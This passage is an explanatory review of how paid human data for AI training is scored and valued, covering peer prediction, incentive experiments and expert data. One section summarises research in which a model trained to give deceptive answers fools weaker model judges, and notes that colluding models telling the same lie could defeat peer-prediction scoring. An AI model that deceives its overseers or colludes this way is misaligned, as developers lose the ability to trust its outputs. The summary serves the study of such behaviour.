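These rules work badly when contributors have something easier to agree on than the truth. Two graders who judge essays by length will agree on individual essays much more often than chance would predict. Contributors who copy the same chatbot cause the same problem for these rules as for Dawid and Skene's method. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't catch them, because their answers match item by item and not just overall.

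*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. The buyer first has a chatbot label the items, then compares contributors only within groups of items that the chatbot labelled identically. If the chatbot chose answer A in 100 preference comparisons, a contributor who copies it also chooses A every time. The copier's answers match a peer's equally often on the same item and on different items, so the copier scores zero. Two careful readers might each prefer B on 20 of the 100, including the same 15. They agree on 90 items, compared with 68 expected by chance, so each scores 0.22 per item.

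Copiers earn exactly nothing only if the buyer's labels account for everything that the copiers' answers have in common with each other and with the truth. That condition failed in the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, because two runs of the same model still resembled each other after adjusting for the buyer's labels. But when the buyer used the same model as the copiers, careful people generally had more in common with each other, beyond the chatbot's labels, than copiers had with anyone. This weaker condition is enough to make full effort pay better than copying or guessing. It doesn't rule out more elaborate cheating, in which someone does the work and then blends their own answers with the chatbot's.

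The tests used real labels from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The team replaced some of the contributors with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often each method scored a real contributor above a cheat, where 50% is no better than chance:

| What people judged | Output agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Correlated agreement | Adjusted for AI labels |
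|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 66% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensiveness | 80% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 60% | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 65% | 68% | 70% | 85% |

The adjustment made little difference on the three kinds of harmful comment but a large one on preference comparisons, which are closest to what AI developers buy. Its results also varied less. In the worst tenth of the preference simulations, its figure was 77% or lower, while the figures for the other three methods were 43% or lower, meaning they tended to rank cheats above real contributors. When there were few copiers, the older methods did about as well as the adjusted one.

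At 85%, the scores still rank a cheat above a real contributor in roughly one pair out of seven, so a buyer could use them to decide whose work to check but should hesitate to withhold pay because of them. An honest contributor whose taste matches the chatbot's would look like a copier. The cheats were also simulated, and the team tested only five models, all from 2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better judges than people, the method could reward mistakes that people have in common.

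### Scoring written work

Two lawyers will never write the same rubric word for word, so written work can't be scored by counting matches. Lu and colleagues return to the original peer prediction rule and use a language model to make the forecast. A review of a research paper scores well if including it in the model's input raises the probability the model assigns to what another reviewer wrote. The buyer doesn't need to know any probabilities, because the language model supplies them.

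A shallow review could predict much of the other review simply by repeating the paper's abstract. In a second version, the language model sees the abstract first, so repeating it does not improve the prediction. The team also had a language model summarise the reviews beforehand to remove similarities of style.

The researchers tested the method on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses and on peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Scores fell when they removed information from a review. On the conference reviews, human reviewers scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5, and showing the abstract first widened the gap between people and models. Current models write much better reviews than GPT-4 did, so that gap may no longer exist. The proof that the method rewards honesty also requires the language model's forecasts to be close to the true probabilities,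 which the researchers call a strong assumption. Nobody was paid according to these scores, so the experiment shows that the method can rank reviews but not that it makes reviewers work harder.

### Models in place of people

Developers have a similar problem when they evaluate a model on questions that they can't answer themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the models' own answers. Several models answer a question, and a separate, often much smaller, model acts as the forecaster. An answer $A_s$ earns

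$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

for each other answer $A_t$, which is how much it helps the forecaster predict that answer. The reasoning is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who hasn't solved it can't predict the solution.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, although the forecaster had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers worked less well. In separate evaluation tests, such judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while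 peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

The results are striking, but only one of the four models supplying answers in the training experiment was told to deceive. If most of them had told the same lie, each lie would have helped to predict the others. The paper's main proofs don't cover such collusion. They also assume either that all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, or that the pool of models is large and varied.

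The truth serum has done less well with models. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items and predict each other's answers. Every variant was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. The difference was statistically significant, and a further 150 questions from three standard tests showed the same pattern. But the variants cut calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21–32%.

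Liu gives several reasons why the theory fits models poorly. Models trained on much of the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who judged separately. If all four learned a false claim from the same web pages, the truth serum has no knowledgeable minority to detect. A model's prediction about the others is also generated text, and may not be consistent with its answer the way a person's beliefs would be.

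A model that is only answering questions also has no stake in its score. A payment rule can affect its behaviour only if developers train on the scores, as Qiu and colleagues did. This may be why the two studies' results differed so much, although they also used different rules and tasks. Training provides the incentive but doesn't correct shared mistakes, which could earn high scores and become more frequent.

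### Use by data companies

None of these studies reports that a data company pays contributors by peer prediction or the truth serum. Some companies may use these rules privately, since firms such as Mercor and Surge AI disclose little about how they score work. But the rules have practical drawbacks. Most need several people on each item, and a contributor's scores are noisy until they have done a lot of work. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that buyers will adopt rules that ask for predictions, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. Lehmann (2024), reviewing the truth serum and its successors, suggests that simple, intuitive methods may be easier to test and apply. Under the truth serum, contributors would also have to accept losing money on an honest answer if, for example, 70% of people gave it when 85% were expected to.

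## Does higher pay produce better data?

All of these payment rules depend on people working more carefully when careful work pays better. Researchers have tested this mostly on Mechanical Turk, where tasks are short and cheap. They found that extra money improves some kinds of work and has no visible effect on others.

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which people put jumbled traffic-camera photos back in order. The photos were taken two seconds apart, so the order was hard to work out when traffic was slow, according to the Penn Gazette. The researchers assigned each person to one of three pay grades without telling them. People on higher pay sorted more photos, but no more accurately. Mason and Watts suggested that people who were paid more also came to think their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others.

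Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 financial and social incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). Most made little difference. Accuracy improved when workers' pay depended on thinking about how others would answer, as under the Bayesian truth serum, and when workers lost money for disagreeing with each other. That penalty also discourages unusual answers, however. With so many schemes in one experiment, one or two could look effective by chance.

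### When a bonus works

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, investigated why earlier results conflicted. They paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk a base of $0.50 to proofread a short article containing 20 planted typos. Some got nothing more, some got an extra $1 however many typos they found, and some got the $1 only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found.

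Each kind of extra payment led people to find an average of 1.3 more typos. The unconditional dollar cost the buyer about $0.77 per extra typo. The bonus cost about $0.36 per extra typo, because just over half of the people missed the target and didn't receive it. Hiring a second reader for $0.50 may have been a better use of the money, since that reader would add about five typos if each reader independently finds half of them.

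In a follow-up with 451 people, a five-cent bonus made no difference, while larger ones helped, with diminishing returns. This may be why Shaw, Horton and Chen saw so little effect from their financial bonuses of three cents on a base of thirty. Yin, Chen and Sun found in 2013 that larger bonuses worked no better than smaller ones, but their smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and they had no group without a bonus.

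The target matters less, within limits. People with a 75% target found 1.2 more typos than the control group, which had no bonus. People with a 25% target found 1.1 more, although the evidence for that result is weaker. A 100% target brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. Another group had to find "at least 5 typos", which is the same as 25% of the 20 typos. They found 1.9 fewer than people with the 25% target, or about 0.8 fewer than the control group. People given a percentage may have kept looking because they didn't know how many typos there were.

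Ho and colleagues then tried other tasks. When people had to say whether two pictures were identical, a $1 bonus for getting 80% right worked better than raising the pay from $0.50 to $1.50. Bonuses had no clear effect on copying out handwriting, where people without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, or on transcribing heavily accented speech, where people got only 75.4% right and had plenty of room to improve.

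Spending more time was associated with better work on two of the four tasks. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task, but people who spent longer on the handwriting or speech tasks did no better. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend that buyers run a small pilot at flat pay and check whether slower workers produce better work. Such a pilot is cheap, but it can't prove that extra effort improves the work, because conscientious people may be both slower and better.

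### Why the results differ

Ho and colleagues explain their results with a model in which a worker chooses the quality of work, $q$, that maximises

$$U(q) = w\,P(\text{paid} \mid q) + b\,P(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $w$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Base pay is uncertain because buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject work. The worker then loses the payment and gets a lower approval rating.

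Suppose a worker thinks that rereading the article would raise the chance of being paid from 80% to 95%, and the chance of a bonus from 30% to 60%. Rereading takes effort that the worker values at 10 cents:

| Offer | Expected gain from rereading | Does the worker reread? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 7.5 cents | No |
| $0.50 plus a possible 5-cent bonus | 9 cents | No |
| $1.50 | 22.5 cents | Yes |
| $0.50 plus a possible $1 bonus | 37.5 cents | Yes |
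| Any guaranteed payment | 0 | No |

The last row matches another part of the proofreading experiment, in which some people learned that finding a single typo would guarantee their base pay. They found fewer typos than people without that guarantee, by 1.5 when there was no bonus and by 1.3 when there was an unconditional dollar. A higher flat rate therefore seems to work partly by giving people more to lose. Contributors at Mercor or Surge AI, who can lose access to work without explanation, may respond to higher pay for the same reason.

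Ho and colleagues also use the model to suggest why Mason and Watts found no improvement. They think the instructions in that experiment may have shown people how much work was enough, so higher pay gave them no reason to do more.

A bonus also needs a test that careful work is clearly more likely to pass. In the earlier example of close preference comparisons, considering every pair instead of 80% of them raised agreement with an expert by only two percentage points, so a $1 bonus for each agreement would pay an average of two cents more per item for the extra care. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* warns researchers that the studies where pay improved performance used tasks with objectively checkable answers.

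Experiments on language-model data have done little to fill this gap. In the 2025 experiment with gold questions on Prolific, Liu and colleagues offered all 90 people the same bonus, so the results can't show whether the bonus improved their work. The way researchers set pay offers little evidence either. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with help from AI, found that in most of them researchers set pay by rule of thumb and didn't explain the amount.

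### Paying by the minute or by the item

The unit of payment can affect quality even when nobody checks the work. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, borrowed a task from Planet Hunters, a project whose volunteers search graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips that passing planets cause. They gave 356 people on Mechanical Turk graphs that volunteers had already examined, some with simulated dips added. They paid people per dip marked, per graph or per minute, at rates that came to roughly $5 an hour:

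| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per dip marked | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 3.7 cents |
| Per graph | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 3.3 cents |
| Per minute | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 4.6 cents |
| Unpaid volunteers | about 50 | 65.6% | 51.8% | none |

People paid per minute worked more slowly and made fewer false marks, but each graph cost 40% more than when people were paid per graph. People paid per dip marked more dips, many of them wrong. Fixed fees per rubric may encourage similar haste. Mao and colleagues also cite a windscreen company that became 44% more productive when it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. The company had a policy to discourage careless work, which is easier to enforce for windscreens because a bad one leaks.

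### Does payment crowd out care?

Santy and colleagues argue that paying more can make data worse in the long run. They say paid contributors start with some interest in doing a task well, but pay and close supervision gradually replace it. As quality falls, buyers respond with more money and tighter control, and contributors focus on finishing quickly and eventually hand the task to a chatbot. Splitting work into small, repetitive pieces speeds up this decline because people lose sight of what the work is for.

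The main experimental evidence that Santy and colleagues cite is a 1973 study of preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Children who had been promised a reward went on to spend less of their free time drawing than children who got a surprise reward or none, and raters judged their drawings slightly worse. Santy and colleagues give two explanations from psychology. People who receive a reward may conclude that they are doing the activity for the reward, and outside control can make an activity feel like an obligation.

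The drawing study is very different from data work. The children already liked drawing, and the clearest result was that they drew less after the rewards stopped. Few people would tag 5,000 Instagram videos for pleasure, and the buyer doesn't need them to continue unpaid. Santy and colleagues also point to the quality of Wikipedia and Reddit, but volunteers there choose their own subjects. A developer that needs a hundred problems on New Hampshire criminal procedure can't wait for volunteers to choose that subject.

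Some evidence on adults is more relevant. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which students answered fifty questions from IQ tests. Students offered a large enough bonus scored higher than those offered none, but those offered a very small bonus scored lower. Some psychologists think the tiny payment weakened the students' own desire to do well, though others dispute this. However, a 1999 review of 74 papers found that performance pay generally improved results on tasks where effort helps.

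The Planet Hunters comparison only slightly supports Santy and colleagues. Overall, paid workers were about as accurate as volunteers. On the hardest graphs, the volunteers made fewer false marks than people paid per graph or per dip, but some volunteers were keen amateur astronomers with far more practice. Many of the paid workers also seemed to care about the result. About a fifth of the reasons they gave for stopping were worries about the quality of their work. Some feared rejection, and others didn't want to supply bad data.

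For short tasks, the evidence for bonuses is stronger than the evidence against them. But the experiments can't rule out the crowding out that Santy and colleagues describe, because it would develop over time and each person typically took part once, for a few minutes. Their concern about control is also more plausible than their concern about pay. The retail specialist turned to chatbots after her time allowance had more than halved, although the shorter allowance could explain this without any loss of interest. Testing the theory properly would require varying pay and monitoring separately over several months.

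Santy and colleagues want more data to be collected through games. Players of the ESP Game, launched in 2004, produced millions of image labels for fun. The researchers acknowledge that they know of no such effort in machine learning that has lasted, and that a game may attract only certain kinds of people. They also suggest rewarding contributors afterwards, without promising anything in advance, so that the reward doesn't become the motive. In the picture experiment, however, a surprise dollar worked no better than a dollar announced beforehand, and regular contributors would soon expect the reward.

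### Matching people to tasks

When more effort doesn't help, as with the accented speech, a buyer may get better data by hiring different people. Someone who grew up with the accent would probably transcribe it more accurately for the same pay.

*Cognitive Bias and Reassignment* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of who contributes good data for language models. The researchers launched a platform that attracted more than 10,000 participants in six months, who supplied over 150,000 entries across more than 200 tasks. That is only about 15 entries per person, so the platform had little evidence of what most of them were good at.

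High-quality data often came from people the researchers had not expected to supply it. Contributors tended to overestimate their ability at certain tasks, which made them less willing to continue. Gao and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. Noisy scores can produce part of this pattern, because someone who scores badly through bad luck will look overconfident. Still, the pattern is a reason not to let contributors choose tasks based only on what they say they are good at.

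The researchers then trained small language models to match groups of contributors with suitable types of task. After the reassignment, engagement and the benefits to the platform both rose significantly. This is encouraging, but more engaged people aren't necessarily more accurate, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of reassignment from that of other changes on a young platform. A stronger test would reassign a random half of the contributors and have experts grade everyone's work without knowing who had been reassigned.

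### Specialists

There is little public evidence about specialists who earn $100 an hour or more. Ho and colleagues designed their tasks to pay about $6 an hour, and their most effective bonuses were worth twice the base pay. On a four-hour rubric at $100 an hour, the equivalent bonus would be $800. A smaller bonus might work too, but nobody appears to have tested this. Specialists have professional reputations and other sources of income, so they may worry less about having their work rejected.

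High pay may matter most by changing who applies, which the experiments also don't measure. Ho and colleagues recruited people for the picture task before assigning their pay, because otherwise most would have picked the better-paid version and the groups would not have been comparable. This isolates the effect of pay on effort. But a platform that advertises $141 an hour for lawyers should attract more experienced applicants than one that advertises $20, even if the higher rate doesn't make any individual lawyer more careful.

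## How much does paid human data improve models?

A developer pays specialists because it expects their work to produce a better model. People often confuse the claim that a particular data set improves a particular model with the claim that paid human data drives AI progress as a whole. An experiment can test the first claim, but the second is much harder to test because nobody can rerun the past few years without paid human data.

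### Early experiments with hard questions

The most carefully controlled experiments are several years old and concern adversarial data collection, the method used in *Beat the Machine*. For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues had 741 people on Mechanical Turk write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned people either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool one of two models, BERT and ELECTRA. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 each time it answered wrongly.

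The researchers then trained models on three sets of about 11,300 questions each, all on the same passages. One set contained questions that had fooled BERT, another was a random sample of all the questions the same writers had produced, and the third contained ordinary questions.

Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped prepare models for other adversarial questions. After this training, a model called RoBERTa answered 21.9% of a set of questions written to fool it exactly right, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. Ordinary questions worked better for most other material. Training on them gave BERT significantly better results on nine of 12 outside data sets, and by more than ten percentage points on six. On biomedical questions, BERT scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions, 30.3% after the random draw and 23.5% after the questions that had fooled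 it.

The bonus-winning questions were therefore worse training data than a random selection of the same people's work, which is a bad sign for bounties that pay only when a model fails. Contributors seem to have learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. In samples of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Wrong answer keys may also have made the data worse, since the researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked.

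In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial data collection needs more time. Contributors read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. Some worked without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and others tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds. One contributor fooled the retrained model by writing that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts.

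In the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model. By round 20, adversarial examples written against the retrained model produced a more accurate one. It got 84.4% of an expert-written test right and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues considered the adversarial examples better value because accuracy had levelled off with ordinary data.

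But this improvement appeared only on the ten paragraphs. On two outside tests of the same skill, all three final models did about as well as the original model, which had not been trained on any of the new examples.

These models were tiny by current standards and were trained only to reproduce given answers. Developers now start with models that contain far more knowledge, and train them by grading their attempts at tasks. The older results are therefore a poor guide to how much today's data helps, but they are a good reason to test a model on material that the data's makers didn't have in mind.

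### Expert rubrics and tasks

Much of the recent evidence comes from companies that sell the data. Surge AI has published a series of studies in which its researchers train an open model on the company's tasks and compare it with the same model beforehand. Mehta and colleagues used about 900 of the *ComplexConstraints* prompts with expert rubrics. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, used tasks in a simulated company. Two more studies used 363 office tasks, and the latest used 1,700 coding tasks:

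| Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 prompts with rubrics | Unseen prompts of the same kind | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| 900 prompts with rubrics | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| Simulated company | Unseen tasks of the same kind | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Simulated company | Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| 363 office tasks | SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
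| 1,700 coding tasks | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| 1,700 coding tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| 1,700 coding tasks | SWE-Marathon (building whole systems) | 5% | 25% |

These are large gains from small data sets. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, 1,700 tasks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), the coding model also improved on all six tests from outside Surge AI, four of which came out after the company had collected its tasks.

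Mehta, Ritchie and Chen think the model learned to finish its work, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. On one coding test, the original model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the checks on the requested feature. In one case, it built nearly everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and so failed 16 of 137 checks. After training, it passed all 137. The training reward probably encouraged this thoroughness. It was the share of checks on the requested feature that the model passed, and it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

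A habit of that kind could carry over to other subjects, as the office tasks suggest. Those tasks included no software engineering, yet *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model checked its work more carefully in both office work and software projects. The companion study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), reports that training began with a fine-tuning stage that relied on a "teacher", so part of the gain may have come from that stage and not from practice on the tasks.

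Surge AI has an obvious interest in these results. The rubric study used a single training run, and the gain on SWE-Marathon was from one task out of 20 to five. A more basic limitation is that none of the before-and-after comparisons includes a copy of the model trained on the same number of AI-written tasks, so they show that the tasks helped but not that experts had to write them.

The effect can also be small. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts with expert criteria. Its average score on those prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Gains on an outside test were too small to distinguish from chance.

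The closest to a direct comparison of human and AI work is a medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, which also sells data. Rubrics written by people and rubrics written by a model from reference answers both produced scores of about 35%, while fine-tuning on expert answers produced 20.4%. How the developer used the experts' knowledge mattered much more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric.

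### The dispute over AI progress as a whole

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that human expert data underlies most AI progress today. He debated this with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel says that computing power grew and algorithms improved between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Mythos, but that developers also built an industry worth tens of billions of dollars to turn experts' judgment into demonstrations and graded tasks. He thinks it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 good at coding without those experts. He expects the same difficulty in teaching models to run a chip factory or persuade Congress to pass a bill, because even very clever people do badly in fields where they have no experience.

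Developers buy tasks that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

Greenblatt agrees that human work matters, but he thinks training tasks have improved since 2024 mainly because developers better understand which tasks to build and use huge amounts of AI labour to build them. He doubts that cutting expert data to a quarter, which would undo its last two doublings, would make a huge difference. He also expects skills to carry over between fields. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to grade, such as writing essays.

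After the interview, Greenblatt estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on having experts label or make individual pieces of data stayed at about $100 million a year. He argues that most labelling requires decent judgment, not more expertise than the model has. He adds that Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or security specialists to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

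That is a personal estimate, and even if it is right, expert data could matter quite a lot. At 75% of the normal speed, four years of progress would take five years and four months. The cap would still allow each company $100 million of expert data a year, but that would be a real cut for the largest buyers. Mercor earned roughly $560 million from developers of general-purpose models in the first half of 2026. If half a dozen companies accounted for nearly all of that, they were each spending an average of about $190 million a year with Mercor alone.

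Surge AI's results partly support both Patel and Greenblatt. A few hundred human-made tasks had a visible effect, as Patel would expect. But if training on office tasks makes a model better at programming, developers may not need experts in every field, which is Greenblatt's point.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "data". Patel and a student, Jerry Han, ran small experiments that combined model designs and data sets from different years since 2019. They concluded, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, that better data explained most of the progress in pretraining. Greenblatt had already objected in the interview that such improvements come mainly from research on how to select and filter web pages, which requires researchers and computing power but hardly any expert-written text. Patel and Han also note that many of the gains of the past two years came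 from reinforcement learning, which their experiments didn't cover.

Progress from data is hard to separate from progress from algorithms, though. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes the success of reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough, because models first had to become good enough to earn some reward on the training tasks.

### Could a shortage of human data stop rapid progress?

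Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. It accepts that better data may explain a large part of recent gains in efficiency. Developers can currently improve data by drawing on experts' knowledge. Once models surpass the experts, AI will have to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking longer about each one, which uses computing power. New techniques will also lack the millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs from which models learned the current ones.

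Forethought argues that this would slow each step without stopping the acceleration. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still speeds up. The argument depends on the percentage slowdown staying about the same. If the steps took 50%, 200% and 500% longer, each would last 18 months and progress would not speed up. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant slowdown, including that every new technique starts without a body of human writing about it, but nobody has yet been able to measure this.

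Forethought also expects AI systems that do research to invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Patel had called this implausible in 2025, because these systems would lack a child's basic learning abilities and yet have to solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. Forethought replies that learning methods often work far outside the field where people developed them. For example, the same method mastered both chess and Go.

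The two positions are closer on the near future. Forethought thinks a shortage of data could plausibly slow AI progress before AI matches human researchers, since few records show good research judgment in action. Paid experts could help produce more of them.

### Data budgets and computing budgets

Greenblatt's guess is that leading developers spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Public figures are patchy, and they differ in how firm they are:

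| Spending | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reinforcement learning environments, in the year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion | Reported discussion of a plan |
| Google, purchase of Mechanize | Nearly $2 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI, computing for research and development, 2024 | $5 billion | Estimate |
| OpenAI, computing for research and development, 2026 | About $19 billion | Projection |
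| MiniMax, the same, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Company disclosure |
| Z.ai, the same, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Company disclosure |

Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's plan with OpenAI's projection, and the two figures give a ratio of about 1 to 19. That is close to Greenblatt's guess, but the figures come from companies of different sizes and cover different periods. The environments also aren't all human-made, and the price of Mechanize includes its staff and software.

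The ratio also depends on which computing costs to count. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending went on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and generating artificial data, among other things. If the share were the same in 2026, final training would cost about $1.9 billion, and a billion dollars of training tasks would equal about half of that.

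Patel responds to the whole comparison by arguing that oil accounts for about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt accepts this but replies that it weakens Patel's own price-based argument, which cited the Mechanize deal as a sign of how much expert data matters.

The missing information is how easily other inputs can replace the data. Suppose data takes 5% of a developer's budget. In a common economic model, the rate of progress is proportional to

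$$D^{0.05}\,C^{0.95}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data and $C$ is everything else. Cutting the data by 90% then slows progress by only 11%, because more of the other inputs can partly make up for it. But if every unit of computing needed a fixed amount of data, the same cut would slow progress by 90%. Data could take 5% of the budget in both cases.

### When AI writes the tasks

AI-made data is the most likely replacement for paid human data, and developers of training methods already use it in sets about as large as those made by experts. *CrossEnv* (2026) trains agents on 2,954 automatically generated demonstrations and tasks. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples with AI-written rubrics beat the alternatives on research tasks and tests of expert reasoning, including GPQA.

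Other evidence is less favourable to AI-generated substitutes. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by models without examples lack much of the detailed structure and clinical grounding of human ones. A rubric can still train a model well even if it differs from an expert's. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which adding more AI-written rubrics brought diminishing returns, while adding human ones kept helping. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many training environments are useless because their makers had AI produce buggy copies of websites.

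Experts also often stay involved when AI does the writing. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, AI-written rubrics worked less well without a reference answer. *Rubricon* (2026) compared two kinds of AI-written rubrics for training, but used expert-written rubrics to judge the resulting models. If AI also wrote the tests, a mistake shared by the model writing the tasks and the model writing the tests could go unnoticed.

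If AI-written tasks keep improving, Greenblatt's position will get stronger, because a cap on expert spending would hold developers back less each year. Patel could still be right about the past, since the models that write the tasks learned partly from expert data. His forecast is most likely to hold in fields where AI can neither find good examples nor check its own answers. Forethought's argument depends on AI continuing to make useful tasks beyond any expert's level, and it relies on the fact that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

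The growth of AI-made data also makes budgets harder to interpret. When a developer replaces a contributor with a model that writes tasks, the spending moves from data to computing. Developers also fine-tune on models' successful attempts at human-written tasks, so one problem written by a lawyer can produce dozens of training examples whose cost is recorded as computing.

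## Do contributors' habits and opinions show up in the model?

When people compare chatbot answers, their choices reflect their tastes as well as their judgments of quality. If they like a particular word, a flattering tone or a familiar plot, the reward model can learn to score answers with it higher. The evidence is stronger for some traits than for others. A few experiments isolate the effect of the contributors by training the same model on different people's ratings. Many more studies compare a model before and after training, or show only that contributors tend to choose answers with a certain feature.

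### Word choice

"Delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific abstracts in 2023 and 2024, probably because researchers were writing with chatbots. A popular explanation for why chatbots use these words so often is that contributors preferred answers containing them. Developers recruited many contributors in African countries, and some commentators suggested that "delve" is more common in the English spoken there, particularly in Nigeria.

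Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found no support for the idea that ChatGPT's overused words come from a regional variety of English. They picked 21 words that ChatGPT overused and whose use had spiked without an obvious reason, then searched for them in samples of English from different countries. No variety used them especially often, although most samples had only about a million words. They also asked people to compare abstracts with and without the words. The results were inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have become wary of "delve" in an opening sentence.

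*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, one from before post-training and one from after. Each version continued 9,853 half-finished abstracts. In the later version, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Meta's post-training included fine-tuning and safety training as well as preference comparisons, so the result can't show that the preference comparisons caused the change.

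Juzek and Ward then tested the preference itself by asking 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, to compare pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content but contained different numbers of the favoured words. After the researchers removed careless answers, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% were for the abstract with more of the words.

That result could be due to chance. The study's main statistical test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. Its other analysis accounts for this and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is large relative to the 2.4-point lead over an even split. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, people chose it only 46.6% of the time.

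If the preference is real, training could still turn it into a strong habit. In the standard theory, the trained model's probability of giving an answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096. If $\beta$ is 10, training multiplies the odds of the favoured version by 2.6. But "underscore" became 29 times as common, which would take a $\beta$ of about 35 even if that one word earned the whole gap. Other causes probably contributed.

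*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the regional explanation. Its lists of words that AI overuses include words for emphasis, importance and care in several languages. Contributors' regional English could explain this only if models carry habits from English into other languages.

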